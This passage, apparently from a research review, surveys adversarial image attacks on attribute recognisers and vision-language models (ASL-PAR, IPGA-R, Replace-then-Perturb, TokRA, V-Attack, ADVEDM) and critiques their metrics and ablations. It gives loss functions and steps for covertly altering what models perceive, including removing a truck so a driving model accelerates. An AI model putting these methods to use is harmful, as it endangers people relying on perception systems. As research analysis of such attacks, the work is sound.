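| Group | True labels | Shifted labels | What happened |
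|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 1 | The only label in the group flips |
| Head | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | One label moves |
| Upper body | 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 0 | Both labels move |
| Lower body | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 | Two labels move, and one stays because only two places are free |
| Feet | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | One label moves |
| Hands | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | There is nothing to move |

If the three labels for feet were "trainers", "leather shoes" and "boots", the shift would change "leather shoes" to "trainers". Except for single-label groups such as gender, each group keeps the same number of attributes, so the recogniser doesn't output a person with no shoes or with three kinds. Kong and colleagues argue that this makes the attack easier and the errors more plausible, so people are less likely to notice them.

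Training then looks for one pattern η, with no pixel value above 10/255, that makes PromptPAR give the shifted answers for all the training pictures. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{label}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{GL}$$

Both terms are cross-entropies, which are low when the model gives high probabilities to the attributes labelled 1 and low probabilities to the rest. The first uses PromptPAR's final probabilities. The second, which Kong and colleagues call semantic perturbation, uses the cosine similarities between CLIP's image vectors and the attribute sentences. This second term is meant to make a picture of leather shoes match the sentence about trainers before the small transformer combines anything. PromptPAR's training uses the same two losses with the true labels.

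Kong and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because adding the pattern to new pictures requires no gradients. But computing the pattern requires PromptPAR's weights, so the attack on PromptPAR itself is white-box in the usual sense.

### Results on four datasets

The main measures are mean accuracy (mA) and F1, which combines the share of reported attributes that are correct with the share of actual attributes that the model reports. The table gives both in percent, with mA first. ANDA is a recent attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image.

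| Dataset | No attack | ASL-PAR | ANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETA | 88.76 / 89.18 | 48.25 / 43.29 | 47.59 / 37.56 |
| PA100K | 87.47 / 90.15 | 50.85 / 51.42 | 51.17 / 46.07 |
| MSP60K | 63.24 / 68.32 | 50.78 / 48.58 | 47.04 / 35.82 |
| RAPv2 | 83.14 / 81.00 | 51.71 / 53.04 | 51.46 / 41.78 |

ASL-PAR's single reusable pattern can severely reduce PromptPAR's accuracy. On PETA, it is about as damaging as NCS, a recent per-image attack that left PromptPAR with an mA of 48.20% and an F1 of 43.79%. ANDA, another per-image attack, lowers F1 more than ASL-PAR does on every dataset, with the largest gaps on MSP60K and RAPv2. These gaps are a reasonable tradeoff for reusability, since ANDA can tailor its perturbation to each test image and ASL-PAR can't. On MSP60K, the pattern is also applied to unfamiliar settings, because the training images come from places such as kitchens and markets and the test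 images come from outdoor scenes.

ASL-PAR's lead over older per-image attacks is harder to believe. On PETA, PGD reduced PromptPAR's mA to 62.37%, barely lower than the 63.09% from FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Yet PGD almost completely defeated Su and Balogh's CLIP classifier with less than half the pixel budget. The tasks differ, but an attack that uses the test image and the model's gradients shouldn't normally do 14 points worse than a fixed pattern, so the older attacks may not have been run at full strength.

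### What an mA of 48% means

Kong and colleagues define mA as the average area under each attribute's precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the recogniser ranks pictures by how likely they are to show the attribute. This is not the usual definition. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2019), a survey that shares an author with the ASL-PAR paper, describes mA as an average of two accuracies, one for pictures with the attribute and one for pictures without it. *Label2Label* (2022) writes the same definition as a formula, which for $M$ attributes amounts to

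$$mA=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{r_j^{+}+r_j^{-}}{2}$$

Here $r_j^{+}$ is the share of pictures with attribute $j$ that the recogniser gets right, and $r_j^{-}$ is the corresponding share for pictures without it.

The published figures almost certainly follow the usual definition. The 88.76% score without an attack is the one Wang and colleagues reported for PromptPAR, in a comparison with the mA of older recognisers. The scores after the attack also fit the usual definition, under which a recogniser that ignores the picture scores exactly 50% on any dataset. ASL-PAR's four results lie between 48% and 52%. The average precision-recall area of such a recogniser would equal the share of pictures with the attribute, which is tiny for rare attributes. Kong and colleagues' formula for accuracy seems to contain a similar mistake. It counts correctly reported absences, but most attributes are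 absent from most pictures, so the 29.02% accuracy reported on PETA after the attack is far too low to have come from that formula.

The 50% mark also helps show what the attack achieves. Suppose 60% of people wear trainers, 30% leather shoes and 10% boots. If the attack shifted everyone's shoe label as intended, to one of the other two kinds at random, the recogniser would never report the right shoes and would wrongly report each kind for half the people not wearing it. The mA for shoes would be (0 + 50)/2 = 25%. But a fixed pattern would have to turn some people's trainers into boots and other people's boots into trainers. It is much easier to make the recogniser report the same shoes for everyone. Boots would be the target for 45% of people, more than any other kind, so reporting boots for everyone would match the most targets. That would give an mA of 50%.

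F1 would be low in that case, because few people wear boots. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition as Label-balanced Multi-label Learning* (2024) explains that mA weighs the presence and absence of an attribute equally, while F1 mainly reflects the attributes that are present. If the pattern gave nearly everyone the same uncommon attributes, we would therefore expect an mA near 50% and a low F1. The averages don't prove this, since some attributes could have shifted completely while others were unaffected. Although the attack is targeted, Kong and colleagues don't report how often PromptPAR gave the shifted answer, nor do they report results for single attributes.

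### How much the semantic loss and the grouping add

In the ablation on PETA, adding the semantic loss made little difference:

| Pattern | mA | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss only, limit of 10/255 | 49.05 | 45.20 |
| Both losses, limit of 10/255 | 48.25 | 43.29 |
| Label loss only, no limit | 47.27 | 42.62 |
| Both losses, no limit | 46.51 | 43.18 |
| Both losses, central square only, no limit | 52.16 | 49.03 |

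With the pixel limit, adding the semantic loss lowers mA by 0.8 points and F1 by 1.9. Without the limit, it lowers mA by a similar amount but raises F1 slightly, so the attack is weaker by that measure. Kong and colleagues conclude that both losses are effective, but the label loss alone causes nearly all the damage. It also works through CLIP's image encoder, so it may already disrupt most of what the semantic loss targets.

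Kong and colleagues didn't test the effect of grouping labels by body part. They could have compared their pattern with one that moves labels anywhere on the list, or with one trained only to make every true label wrong. If either did as much damage, the grouping would at most make the errors more plausible, and they didn't measure plausibility either.

The central square raises further doubts about whether the attack affects body parts separately. It measures 30 by 30 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, so it covers less than 2% of the area and is normally nowhere near the head or feet. Yet it brings the average over all 35 attributes down to about 52%. If the labels for hair and shoes had survived, others would have had to fall far below 50% to produce that average. A more likely explanation is that the square disrupts PromptPAR's reading of the whole person. (Kong and colleagues also tried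 a printed version of the square and tested the full pattern on other recognisers, where it did much less harm.)

### When attributes overlap

Kong and colleagues expected their attack to work well on RAPv2, because its longer list of attributes gives more options for shifting a label, but the pattern did less damage there than on PETA or PA100K. They attribute this to abstract attributes such as occupation, which overlap with attributes of body parts. In *A Richly Annotated Dataset for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2016), which introduced the first version of RAP, shop clerks were easiest for recognition models to identify from the front, where their uniform is visible. If an attack shifts the label for upper clothing, it also disturbs the evidence for "clerk", whatever the shifted occupation label is.

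A test with patterns trained on other datasets fits this explanation. The pattern trained on PETA, whose attributes mostly belong to one body part, reduced F1 on RAPv2 to 46.94%, while the pattern trained on RAPv2 reduced it only to 53.04%. RAPv2's pictures are therefore not especially hard to attack, and the problem is probably training on its labels. However, the result also suggests that the damage doesn't depend much on the exact labels, because the PETA pattern was not trained on RAPv2's labels.

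The attacks did worse on the scenes in CAUP's tests and the occupations in RAPv2, and in both cases the attributes had no clear location in the image. Both sets of researchers offered this as an explanation after seeing the results, and neither compared abstract and physical attributes within one dataset.

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, studied overlapping labels directly, though for objects instead of attributes and with a separate perturbation for each image. In one example, their attack made a recogniser miss a bicycle. At lower strengths, the recogniser still reported a vehicle and a wheeled vehicle, and at higher strengths the label "person" also changed, although the attack didn't target it. When a second loss was added to keep the other labels unchanged, its gradient often pointed in nearly the opposite direction to that of the attack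 loss, so the two counteracted each other. Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect this happens because the recogniser has learned which labels tend to occur together.

Their solution is to attack the labels that logically depend on the target as well, and to remove from the perturbation any component that would affect the rest. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the labels that should stay the same, they multiply a candidate perturbation by

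$$P=I-\frac{gg^\top}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

which leaves only the part at right angles to $g$. For small perturbations, moving in such a direction leaves the total loss on the other labels roughly constant, though single labels may still change in ways that cancel out.

Neither CAUP nor ASL-PAR has a constraint of this kind, and adding one would be harder for a reusable pattern than for a perturbation made for one picture, which has to avoid only one direction. The gradient $g$ changes from picture to picture, so a reusable pattern would have to avoid a different direction for every picture it might be added to, including pictures the attacker has never seen.

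## Can an attacker change one detail and leave the rest of the picture alone?

Even an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each picture needs a representation that at least partly separates the detail from everything else. Generative VLMs have several candidate representations because their language models receive dozens or hundreds of vectors per picture instead of one.

Researchers have tried to confine the change to a few projector outputs, an edited region of the picture, individual image tokens, or features inside the encoder's attention layers. Only the projector experiments include attributes such as colour and material, and they mix these with whole objects. In the others, researchers replaced, removed or added whole objects.

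### Thirty-two summaries of one picture

Cao and colleagues attack through the Q-Former, the projector in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The Q-Former has 32 learned vectors, called queries. Each query assigns a weight to every image patch and computes a weighted mix of the patches' contents. The language model receives these 32 outputs instead of the patches.

Developers train a Q-Former in two stages. In the first, it learns to match images with captions and to write captions, using a text network that shares some of its layers. In the second, developers connect it to a frozen language model and train it further. Cao and colleagues use a Q-Former that has finished only the first stage. They argue that it hasn't yet adapted to a particular language model, so perturbations computed on it should work on more victim models. The Q-Former's text network also lets the attacker compare each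 query output with words.

The attack relies on different query outputs representing different aspects of the picture. If one output described a house and another a boy's snowsuit, the attacker could alter the first and leave the second unchanged. The training doesn't assign queries to objects or attributes, so this separation is an assumption, as it was for the five pseudo-tokens of Bian and colleagues. It is somewhat safer here because each query can draw on different patches, whereas the five inversion networks all started from the same image vector.

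### Three losses and a penalty

The basic attack, Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA), takes a target text, such as "red", and a clean text that fits the original picture. It turns the three losses from stage one of the Q-Former's training against the model. Write $q'_i$ for the query outputs of the attacked picture, and $e_{tar}$ and $e_{clean}$ for the embeddings of the two texts. The contrastive loss is

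$$\mathcal L_{ITC}=\gamma\,s_{clean}-s_{tar},\qquad s_{tar}=\max_i\cos(q'_i,e_{tar})$$

$$s_{clean}=\max\big(\max_i\cos(q'_i,e_{clean})-s_{tar},\ 0\big)$$

with γ = 1 in the experiments. Suppose the best match with the clean text is 0.30 and the best match with the target text is 0.18. Then $s_{clean}$ is 0.12 and the loss is 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.06. Once the target text matches better than the clean text, $s_{clean}$ is zero, and the attacker can lower the loss only by improving the target match further.

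The generation loss measures how unlikely the Q-Former's text network is to write the target text from the query outputs. With $\ell$ for the cross-entropy, it is

$$\mathcal L_{ITG}=u_{tar}+\gamma\max\big(u_{tar}-\ell(q',t_{clean}),\ 0\big),\qquad u_{tar}=\ell(q',t_{tar})$$

The extra term applies only while the network is still more likely to generate the clean text than the target text. The matching loss, $\mathcal L_{ITM}$, uses a small classifier that scores how well a picture and a text match, averaged over all 32 queries. The loss is low when the classifier labels the target text a match and the clean text a mismatch. When Cao and colleagues tested the losses separately in attacks on the whole picture, the generation loss had the most effect.

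IPGA can combine the sum of these losses, $\mathcal L_Q$, with an ordinary loss on CLIP's whole-image vector:

$$\mathcal L_{IPGA}=\alpha\,\mathcal L_Q+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{Encoder}$$

The paper gives two conflicting values of α for attacks on a single detail. The method description sets α = 1, which removes the whole-image loss, but the experimental settings list α = 0, which would remove the Q-Former losses under the paper's formula. According to both passages, only the Q-Former losses should remain, so the zero is probably a mistake, or the code defines α the other way round. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to know which, because if the code reverses α, the value of 0.25 that worked best for whole-picture attacks gives the Q-Former losses a weight of 75%, not 25%.

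None of this protects the snowsuit, since the generation and matching losses involve all 32 outputs. The full attack, IPGA-R, therefore adds a penalty. At every step, it finds the three query outputs most similar to the target text and lets them move freely. It penalises the other 29 for leaving their clean values $q_i$:

$$\mathcal L_{IPGA\text{-}R}=\mathcal L_{IPGA}+\lambda\sum_{i\notin\text{top 3}}\|q'_i-q_i\|_2^2,\qquad \lambda=10^{-4}$$

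This is the general objective for replacing one attribute, with query outputs in place of attribute vectors. The penalty can matter even with λ at 0.0001, because it sums squared distances over 29 long vectors. If each vector moved by a squared distance of 50, the penalty would be 0.0001 × 29 × 50 ≈ 0.15, enough to cancel most of a typical gain in the contrastive loss.

The attack chooses the three free outputs based on the target text, not on the object the attacker wants to change. If a red car is parked in front of the brown house, the outputs most similar to "red" may well describe the car. A longer target text can help by naming the object. For one picture, Cao and colleagues used a sentence about the colour of a person's coat.

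The main illustration is a photograph of a boy in a snowsuit near a brown house, with "red" as the target for the house. IPGA-R raised the highest similarity between a query output and "red" from 0.179 to 0.356, while the similarity to "snowsuit" stayed about the same. The rise is unsurprising because the attack directly maximises the similarity to "red". It is more telling that the query output closest to "red" drew almost entirely on the patches showing the house, and focused on them more sharply than with IPGA alone, but this is only one picture.

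### What happened to the other answers

For a larger test, Cao and colleagues used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They paired each attacked question with an unrelated one, and GPT-4o wrote a false answer to the attacked question as the target. They kept only the 1,065 cases in which all five victim models answered both questions correctly before the attack, so CleanACC started at 100%. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

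The strongest earlier attack in the comparison was *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to replace the content of a whole picture. At each step, a captioning model describes the current version of the attacked picture. The attack blends the embeddings of the picture and caption, pulls the blend towards a target caption and its matching picture, and pushes it away from the original caption and picture. The table gives ASR and then CleanACC, in percent.

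| Victim | Chain of Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7 / 60.9 | 83.0 / 80.6 | 83.3 / 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8 / 70.1 | 83.2 / 80.5 | 85.8 / 86.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7 / 65.8 | 66.6 / 70.8 | 66.9 / 74.2 |
| LLaVA | 61.2 / 64.6 | 66.3 / 74.7 | 65.5 / 76.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6 / 74.0 | 53.9 / 82.3 | 52.4 / 83.4 |

On BLIP-2, IPGA-R is only slightly better than Chain of Attack at producing the false answer, but it preserves far more of the other answers. The comparison slightly favors IPGA-R, since Chain of Attack rewards moving away from the original caption and doesn't reward preserving the background. A useful control would add a penalty to Chain of Attack for changing unrelated patches. If CleanACC then rose to about 85%, the Q-Former would not be essential for preserving the other answers.

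Most of the improvement in CleanACC also comes before the penalty is added. On BLIP-2, switching from Chain of Attack to IPGA raises CleanACC by 19.6 points, and the penalty adds 4.6. On LLaVA-NeXT, the penalty adds only 1.2 points and lowers ASR by 1.5 points. This makes sense because LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT have no Q-Former, and keeping 29 query outputs stable doesn't necessarily stop the patch vectors from changing.

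Even with IPGA-R, about one unrelated answer in seven becomes wrong on BLIP-2, and about one in four on MiniGPT-4. Leaving more query outputs free made this worse. In tests with one to nine free outputs on both models, CleanACC fell as the number grew, while ASR peaked at three.

These figures cover changes to both attributes and whole objects. In one case, IPGA-R changed MiniGPT-4's answer about a material from "wood" to "metal", and the model still recognized the ripe apples in the picture. In another, the attack made a model mistake a cat for a dog. Cao and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately, so the success rate for attributes could be much higher or lower than the average.

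The unrelated question also always concerns another part of the picture, such as the snowsuit, so it can't show whether the model still recognises the red house as a house or gives the same answers about its windows. For an attacker who wants to change only the colour, the object's other attributes are probably the hardest things to preserve.

IPGA-R takes about 73 seconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with 94 for Chain of Attack. IPGA-R did much worse against commercial models than against these five.

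### Painting the replacement first

When an attack makes a model answer one question falsely, the model's answers to later questions may not fit the false one. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture with books, alphabet blocks, pencils, a drawing and an apple. An ordinary targeted attack pulls the whole-image vector towards "a baseball", a text that contains no information about the books or the pencils. The model then reports a baseball, but gives unnatural answers to follow-up questions, such as what is underneath it.

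Their solution is to make a picture of the intended result and use that as the target. To turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign, the attack takes three steps:

1. A segmentation model receives the picture and the words "stop sign", and marks the pixels that belong to the sign.
2. An image generator erases the marked region and paints a 50 mph sign into the gap. This gives an edited picture $x_{edit}$.
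3. The attacker perturbs the original picture until the victim's vision encoder produces nearly the same patch features for it as for $x_{edit}$.

The victim never receives the edited picture, in which anyone could see the new sign. It receives the original with a faint perturbation. If $E_p$ is the feature vector for patch $p$, the squared distance that the third step reduces has two parts:

$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{sign}}\|E_p(x+\delta)-E_p(x_{edit})\|^2+\sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{sign}}\|E_p(x+\delta)-E_p(x_{edit})\|^2$$

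The sum over the sign pulls its patches towards the replacement. The edited picture has the same pixels as the original everywhere else, so the other sum keeps the features there roughly unchanged. A single target picture therefore serves the purpose of both the attack loss and the penalty in IPGA-R, and the attacker doesn't have to guess which features represent the sign. The features outside the sign differ slightly between the two pictures because the encoder mixes information across patches. This may help with follow-up questions, since the patches around the sign adapt to the new sign.

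Jang and colleagues also developed a stronger search procedure, Contrastive-Adv. During the search, it randomly rotates, flips and resizes the edited picture and rearranges the attacked picture's features to match. It subtracts 0.3 times the distance to the original picture's features from the loss, which rewards moving away from the original. This reward applies to the background too, so it partly works against keeping the background unchanged.

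The test set has 100 pictures and 1,001 questions. After the replacement, the answers to 499 questions should change and the other 502 should stay the same. Five VLMs supplied reference answers for the original and edited pictures. For questions whose answers should change, an attack succeeds if the victim's answer is closer to the reference for the edited picture than to the one for the original. The table shows the percentage of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 that succeeded according to most of the five references, with closeness measured by shared words.

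| Target and procedure | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image vector pulled towards a text, basic search | 43.5 | 55.3 | 60.7 |
| Patch features of the edited picture, basic search | 38.3 | 50.5 | 62.5 |
| Patch features of the edited picture, Contrastive-Adv | 45.7 | 64.9 | 76.8 |

With the same basic search, the edited picture was a worse target than plain text at 4/255 and 8/255, and only slightly better at 16/255. Matching every patch is harder than moving one vector, so a small perturbation budget may not be enough. The large improvement comes from Contrastive-Adv, although that procedure also needs an edited picture.

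The attacks scored almost identically on the questions whose answers should stay the same, so Jang and colleagues ranked the attacks by how similar their answers were to the references. The edited picture with the basic search had the best average rank, 1.24, followed by Contrastive-Adv with 1.29 and the text target with 1.35. These differences are small, so the test gives only weak evidence that painting the replacement first protects the rest of the picture.

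The examples are better evidence for coherence. In one, the attacker replaced a man's phone with boxing gloves. LLaVA-1.5 still described the man as concentrating on his phone after the text-based attack, but described him as concentrating on the gloves after the attack with the edited picture.

All the published examples replace whole objects, and Jang and colleagues didn't try changing attributes. The method should extend easily to them, since an image editor can turn a coat blue as readily as it can swap an apple for a baseball. A recoloured coat would also keep its shape and position, so there would be fewer changes to reproduce with the perturbation.

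### Matching every token

An attacker with full access to the victim's vision system can match an image's features to a target's at the point where the language model receives them. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. The target in their attack, TokRA, was a completely different photograph rather than an edited copy of the original, so they were trying to replace everything in the picture.

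Qwen3-VL passes a picture to its language model in four streams of tokens. One stream enters at the input, and the others join the early layers. Each token position corresponds to a fixed region of the picture, so the attack can match the top left of one photograph with the top left of the other. If $f_s^{(i)}$ is token $i$ in stream $s$, and each stream has $N$ tokens, TokRA minimises

$$-\frac14\sum_{s=1}^{4}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_{target})\big)$$

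Zhang and colleagues set a strict standard for success. If the original photograph shows a dog and the target shows a cat, Qwen3-VL has to name the cat as the main object, say that there is a cat, and say that there is no dog, each in a separate conversation. Over 469 pairs of photographs, TokRA met this standard 8.7% of the time at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. On short videos, it reached 35.9% at only 1/255.

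These budgets are far smaller than in most targeted attacks, but the perturbations also had to meet fewer requirements. Zhang and colleagues computed them directly on the model under attack and didn't require them to work on other models or survive compression. They used a single language model to judge all the answers, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

#### When two pictures fuse

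Many of the failures were partial. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target object in 80.6% of pairs, but in about half of these it still reported the original object or named something else as the main one. Sometimes the language model merged the two pictures into one scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In the dog-to-cat example, the model described the tabby cat from the target photograph lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original.

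Fusion was stranger in video, as when Zhang and colleagues perturbed a film scene towards a video of somebody peeling a potato. The model described someone peeling an object with a knife, but in the film's outdoor setting and with the woman and watermark from the film. When they asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video.

Fusion makes CleanACC harder to interpret. The stone steps survived an attack that tried to replace every token in the picture, so a correct answer about the background doesn't show that the attacker confined the change. The attack may have been too weak to change the background. Raising the budget can help tell these cases apart, because the background should still survive if the attack is confined.

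Another of their experiments shows that an attack can remove the old content without adding the new. They adapted PA-Attack, which was designed to disrupt the encoder's features, to pull those features towards the target photograph. At 16/255, the model's answers denied that the original object was present in 31% of pairs but named the target as the main object in fewer than 1%. An attack on an attribute could easily have the same result, so that the model stops reporting a red coat but doesn't report a blue one.

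Zhang and colleagues argue that TokRA works because it controls every visual token the language model receives. But in their own ablation, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, matching all four streams succeeded in 38.2% of pairs, while matching only the three streams that join the early layers succeeded in 50.1%. Matching only the input stream succeeded in 12.6%. An attacker with a limited budget may do better by concentrating on the most influential tokens.

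TokRA could attack a single attribute if its target were an edited copy of the original image, as in Replace-then-Perturb. Most tokens would then already be close to their targets, and the attack would mainly have to change the tokens for the coat. Neither group has run this experiment.

### Features that haven't mixed yet

Matching patches with a text, without an edited picture, is also difficult because by the end of the vision encoder, a patch's feature vector contains information from the rest of the picture too. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore attacks the features slightly earlier, inside the last attention layer.

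An attention layer computes a value vector $v_j$ for each patch. It then gives patch $i$ a weighted sum of the value vectors from all the patches:

$$o_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

The value vector is what patch $j$ contributes before the layer mixes the patches. Earlier layers have already mixed them, so the vector isn't purely local, but it avoids the last round of mixing. In an example picture, the value vector that best matched "dog" had a similarity of 0.28 to the word, compared with 0.22 for the best ordinary patch feature. For "horse", the similarities were 0.33 and 0.25. The value vectors with high similarity also came from patches on the animals, while the matching ordinary patch features were scattered over the picture.

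To turn a dog into a cat, V-Attack repeats four steps:

1. It extracts the value vectors from the last attention layer of each surrogate.
2. It passes them through one more attention step, in which they are compared only with each other, to strengthen what related patches have in common.
3. It marks every patch whose similarity to "dog" lies above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity in the picture. If the similarities run from 0.04 to 0.28, the threshold is 0.16.
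4. It perturbs the picture to make the marked vectors less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat".

The last step maximises

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{marked}}\big[\cos(\tilde v_i,t_{cat})-\cos(\tilde v_i,t_{dog})\big]$$

where $\tilde v_i$ is the vector after the extra attention step. Unlike IPGA-R, V-Attack has no penalty for changing anything else. It leaves the other patches out of the loss, but the perturbation covers the whole picture and can still affect them.

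Nie and colleagues tested V-Attack on 300 photographs with a budget of 16/255, twice that of Cao and colleagues, using three CLIP-type models as surrogates. V-Attack averaged 0.567 for captions and 0.560 for answers to questions across LLaVA, InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o. The best earlier attack, M-Attack, averaged 0.450 and 0.411.

Each answer scores 1 if it mentions the cat and not the dog, 0 if it mentions the dog and not the cat, and 0.5 otherwise, including when it mentions neither. The average score is therefore not the share of attacks that succeeded. An average of 0.56 could mean that 56% of the attacks succeeded completely and the rest failed, or that 12% succeeded completely and the other 88% scored 0.5.

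A smaller perturbation budget reduced the effect. On 1,000 other photographs, the average caption score fell from 0.421 at 16/255 to 0.292 at 8/255 on DeepSeek-VL, and from 0.424 to 0.315 on InternVL.

The ablations support both main ideas. Removing the step that marks the relevant patches lowered the question score on DeepSeek-VL from 0.636 to 0.463. An otherwise identical attack on ordinary patch features did worse than V-Attack on every model tested. The extra attention step raised the question score on DeepSeek-VL from 0.521 to 0.636 but made almost no difference to captions.

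It is less clear whether V-Attack leaves the rest of the picture alone. In one example, GPT-4o described a nonexistent apple next to a black office telephone that was really in the photograph. But all three questions about each photograph concerned the attacked object, and Nie and colleagues report no score for anything else. Their results show that targeting the right patches makes a replacement more successful, but not that it does less damage elsewhere.

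The test also excluded subtle changes. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that looked clearly different from the original object, so a bulldog could become a raccoon but a coffee cup could not become a mug. An attacker could enter "red coat" and "blue coat" instead of "dog" and "cat", but those phrases share a word and probably have much more similar text vectors, so the loss would be based on a smaller difference. The marking step might also select other red things in the picture.

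### Making a truck disappear

An attacker targeting a self-driving car or a robot has to preserve the rest of the scene to control what the system does, as well as to hide the attack. *ADVEDM* (2025) concerns VLMs that reason step by step about a camera picture and then choose an action. In one example, an older attack made such a model see a plate of fruit and a cat instead of a road. The model concluded that it could make no driving decision, so the attack stopped the system but didn't make it take a wrong action. To cause a wrong action, the attacker has to leave a believable road in the picture.

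The attack has two versions. ADVEDM-R removes an object, and ADVEDM-A adds one. Both use the victim's own vision encoder and the text encoder that goes with it, but not its language model. To remove a truck, ADVEDM-R first finds the 20% of patches most similar to the word "truck". It then minimises

$$0.5\,\mathcal L_{cls}+2\,\mathcal L_p+0.2\,\mathcal L_{fix}$$

The first term makes the whole-image vector less similar to "truck". The second pulls the features of the selected patches towards those of a copy of the picture with those patches blacked out. The third keeps the features of the other patches close to their original values and takes into account how much the encoder attends to those patches.

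Adding an object takes more preparation. The attacker chooses a region of 100 by 100 pixels, usually in the background, and generates a reference picture of the object, such as a pedestrian. ADVEDM-A pulls the region's features towards those of the reference picture, and the whole-image vector towards a blend of the original and reference pictures. *ADVEDM* says a word alone wouldn't be enough as a reference because of the gap between image and text vectors. The attack also has to increase the encoder's attention to the region, since empty background normally receives little.

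The main test used 1,000 photographs, five VLMs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The preservation rate in the table is the share of objects in the model's original description that also appear in its description of the attacked picture. The last two attacks in the table are the whole-image attacks of Zhao and colleagues.

| Attack | ASR | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADVEDM-R | 76.8% | 66.7% |
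| ADVEDM-A | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| PGD on the image embedding | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| Towards a text (MF-it) | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| Towards a generated picture (MF-ii) | 85.2% | 11.3% |

The older attacks have similar or higher success rates, but they destroy most of the scene, which makes it easier to remove any one object, such as a truck. Both versions of ADVEDM preserve more than three times as much of the scene.

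The preservation rate slightly understates how well ADVEDM-R does, because its formula counts the removed object among those that should survive. If the original description lists five objects, an attack that removes the truck and leaves everything else intact scores only 80%. ADVEDM-A's score is not capped this way, which may explain part of its higher rate.

In a smaller test on 100 photographs, dropping the penalty that protects the other patches reduced the preservation rate to about 35% for removal and 40% for addition. The penalty therefore matters more here than in IPGA-R, where most of the preservation came from the choice of features. A bigger budget can also make a confined attack worse. In the same test, a perturbation of 4/255 was too weak to change much, but the preservation rate dropped sharply from 12/255 upwards. Using the whole budget makes sense if the attacker only wants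 a high ASR, but a smaller perturbation may work better for changing a single detail.

The advantage was much larger when the models had to make decisions. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose the action that would make sense with the object missing or added. On 100 road scenes from DriveLM-nuScenes, a dataset for driving models, ADVEDM-R succeeded 80.8% of the time and ADVEDM-A 76.3%, while none of the older attacks averaged more than 20%. When the task was to direct a robot arm to move objects on a desk, the rates were 68.8% for ADVEDM-R and 64.5% for ADVEDM-A.

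In one road scene, the traffic light was green and a truck was driving ahead. Without an attack, the model's decision was to continue at a safe distance. After ADVEDM-R removed the truck, the model still recognised the green light, but its output described the lane as clear and allowed acceleration. After ADVEDM-A added a pedestrian, the decision was to brake. As with AP-Attack, these perturbations were digital, not physical.

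*ADVEDM* covers only whether an object is present, and leaves changes to its position or its relation to other objects for future work. On the road, the attacks could remove or add targets such as traffic lights. The researchers didn't test turning a red light green, which would be an attack on an attribute.

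## Why do these attacks carry over to unseen models, and where do they stop?

Most of the attacks on single details relied on knowing the victim model's vision encoder. *ADVEDM* and TokRA used that encoder directly, and Cao and colleagues gave their surrogate the same encoder as each open-source victim. Some attacks succeed without this knowledge. AP-Attack, for example, severely disrupted re-id systems with unfamiliar architectures and training data.

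Researchers mainly offer two explanations for why these attacks transfer, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. The first is that many models contain the same pretrained encoder, so an attack that fools the encoder fools all of them. The second is that a direction defined by words, such as "red coat", means much the same in different networks, while a direction computed on a single classifier may depend on quirks that other networks lack.

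### Shared encoders

Let $E$ be a VLM's vision encoder and $h$ everything that comes after it, so that the answer to question $q$ about picture $x$ is $h(E(x), q)$. If an attacker makes the features of a picture match those of a target picture $x^*$ exactly, then

$$E(x+\delta)=E(x^*)\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(E(x+\delta),q)=h(E(x^*),q)$$

for every $h$ and every question. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the projector or the language model. Zini and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore compute a perturbation on an open model and use it against any system with the same encoder. They attacked a Qwen2.5-VL model with about 3 billion parameters, whose encoder also serves the 72-billion-parameter version, where it makes up only 0.9% of the model. However, they tested each perturbation only on the model they had computed it for.

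*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tried to make open VLMs give a chosen caption for an unrelated photograph, using 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen meaning. The first two attacks are from Zhao and colleagues. One pulls the picture towards a text, and the other pulls it towards a generated image.

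| Victim | Vision encoder | Language model | Text target | Image target | Chain of Attack | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | FLAN-T5 | 70.6 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 94.7 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna-13B | 73.7 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna-13B | 72.0 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 95.6 |
| LLaVA | CLIP | Vicuna-13B | 27.6 | 61.0 | 42.4 | 96.4 |

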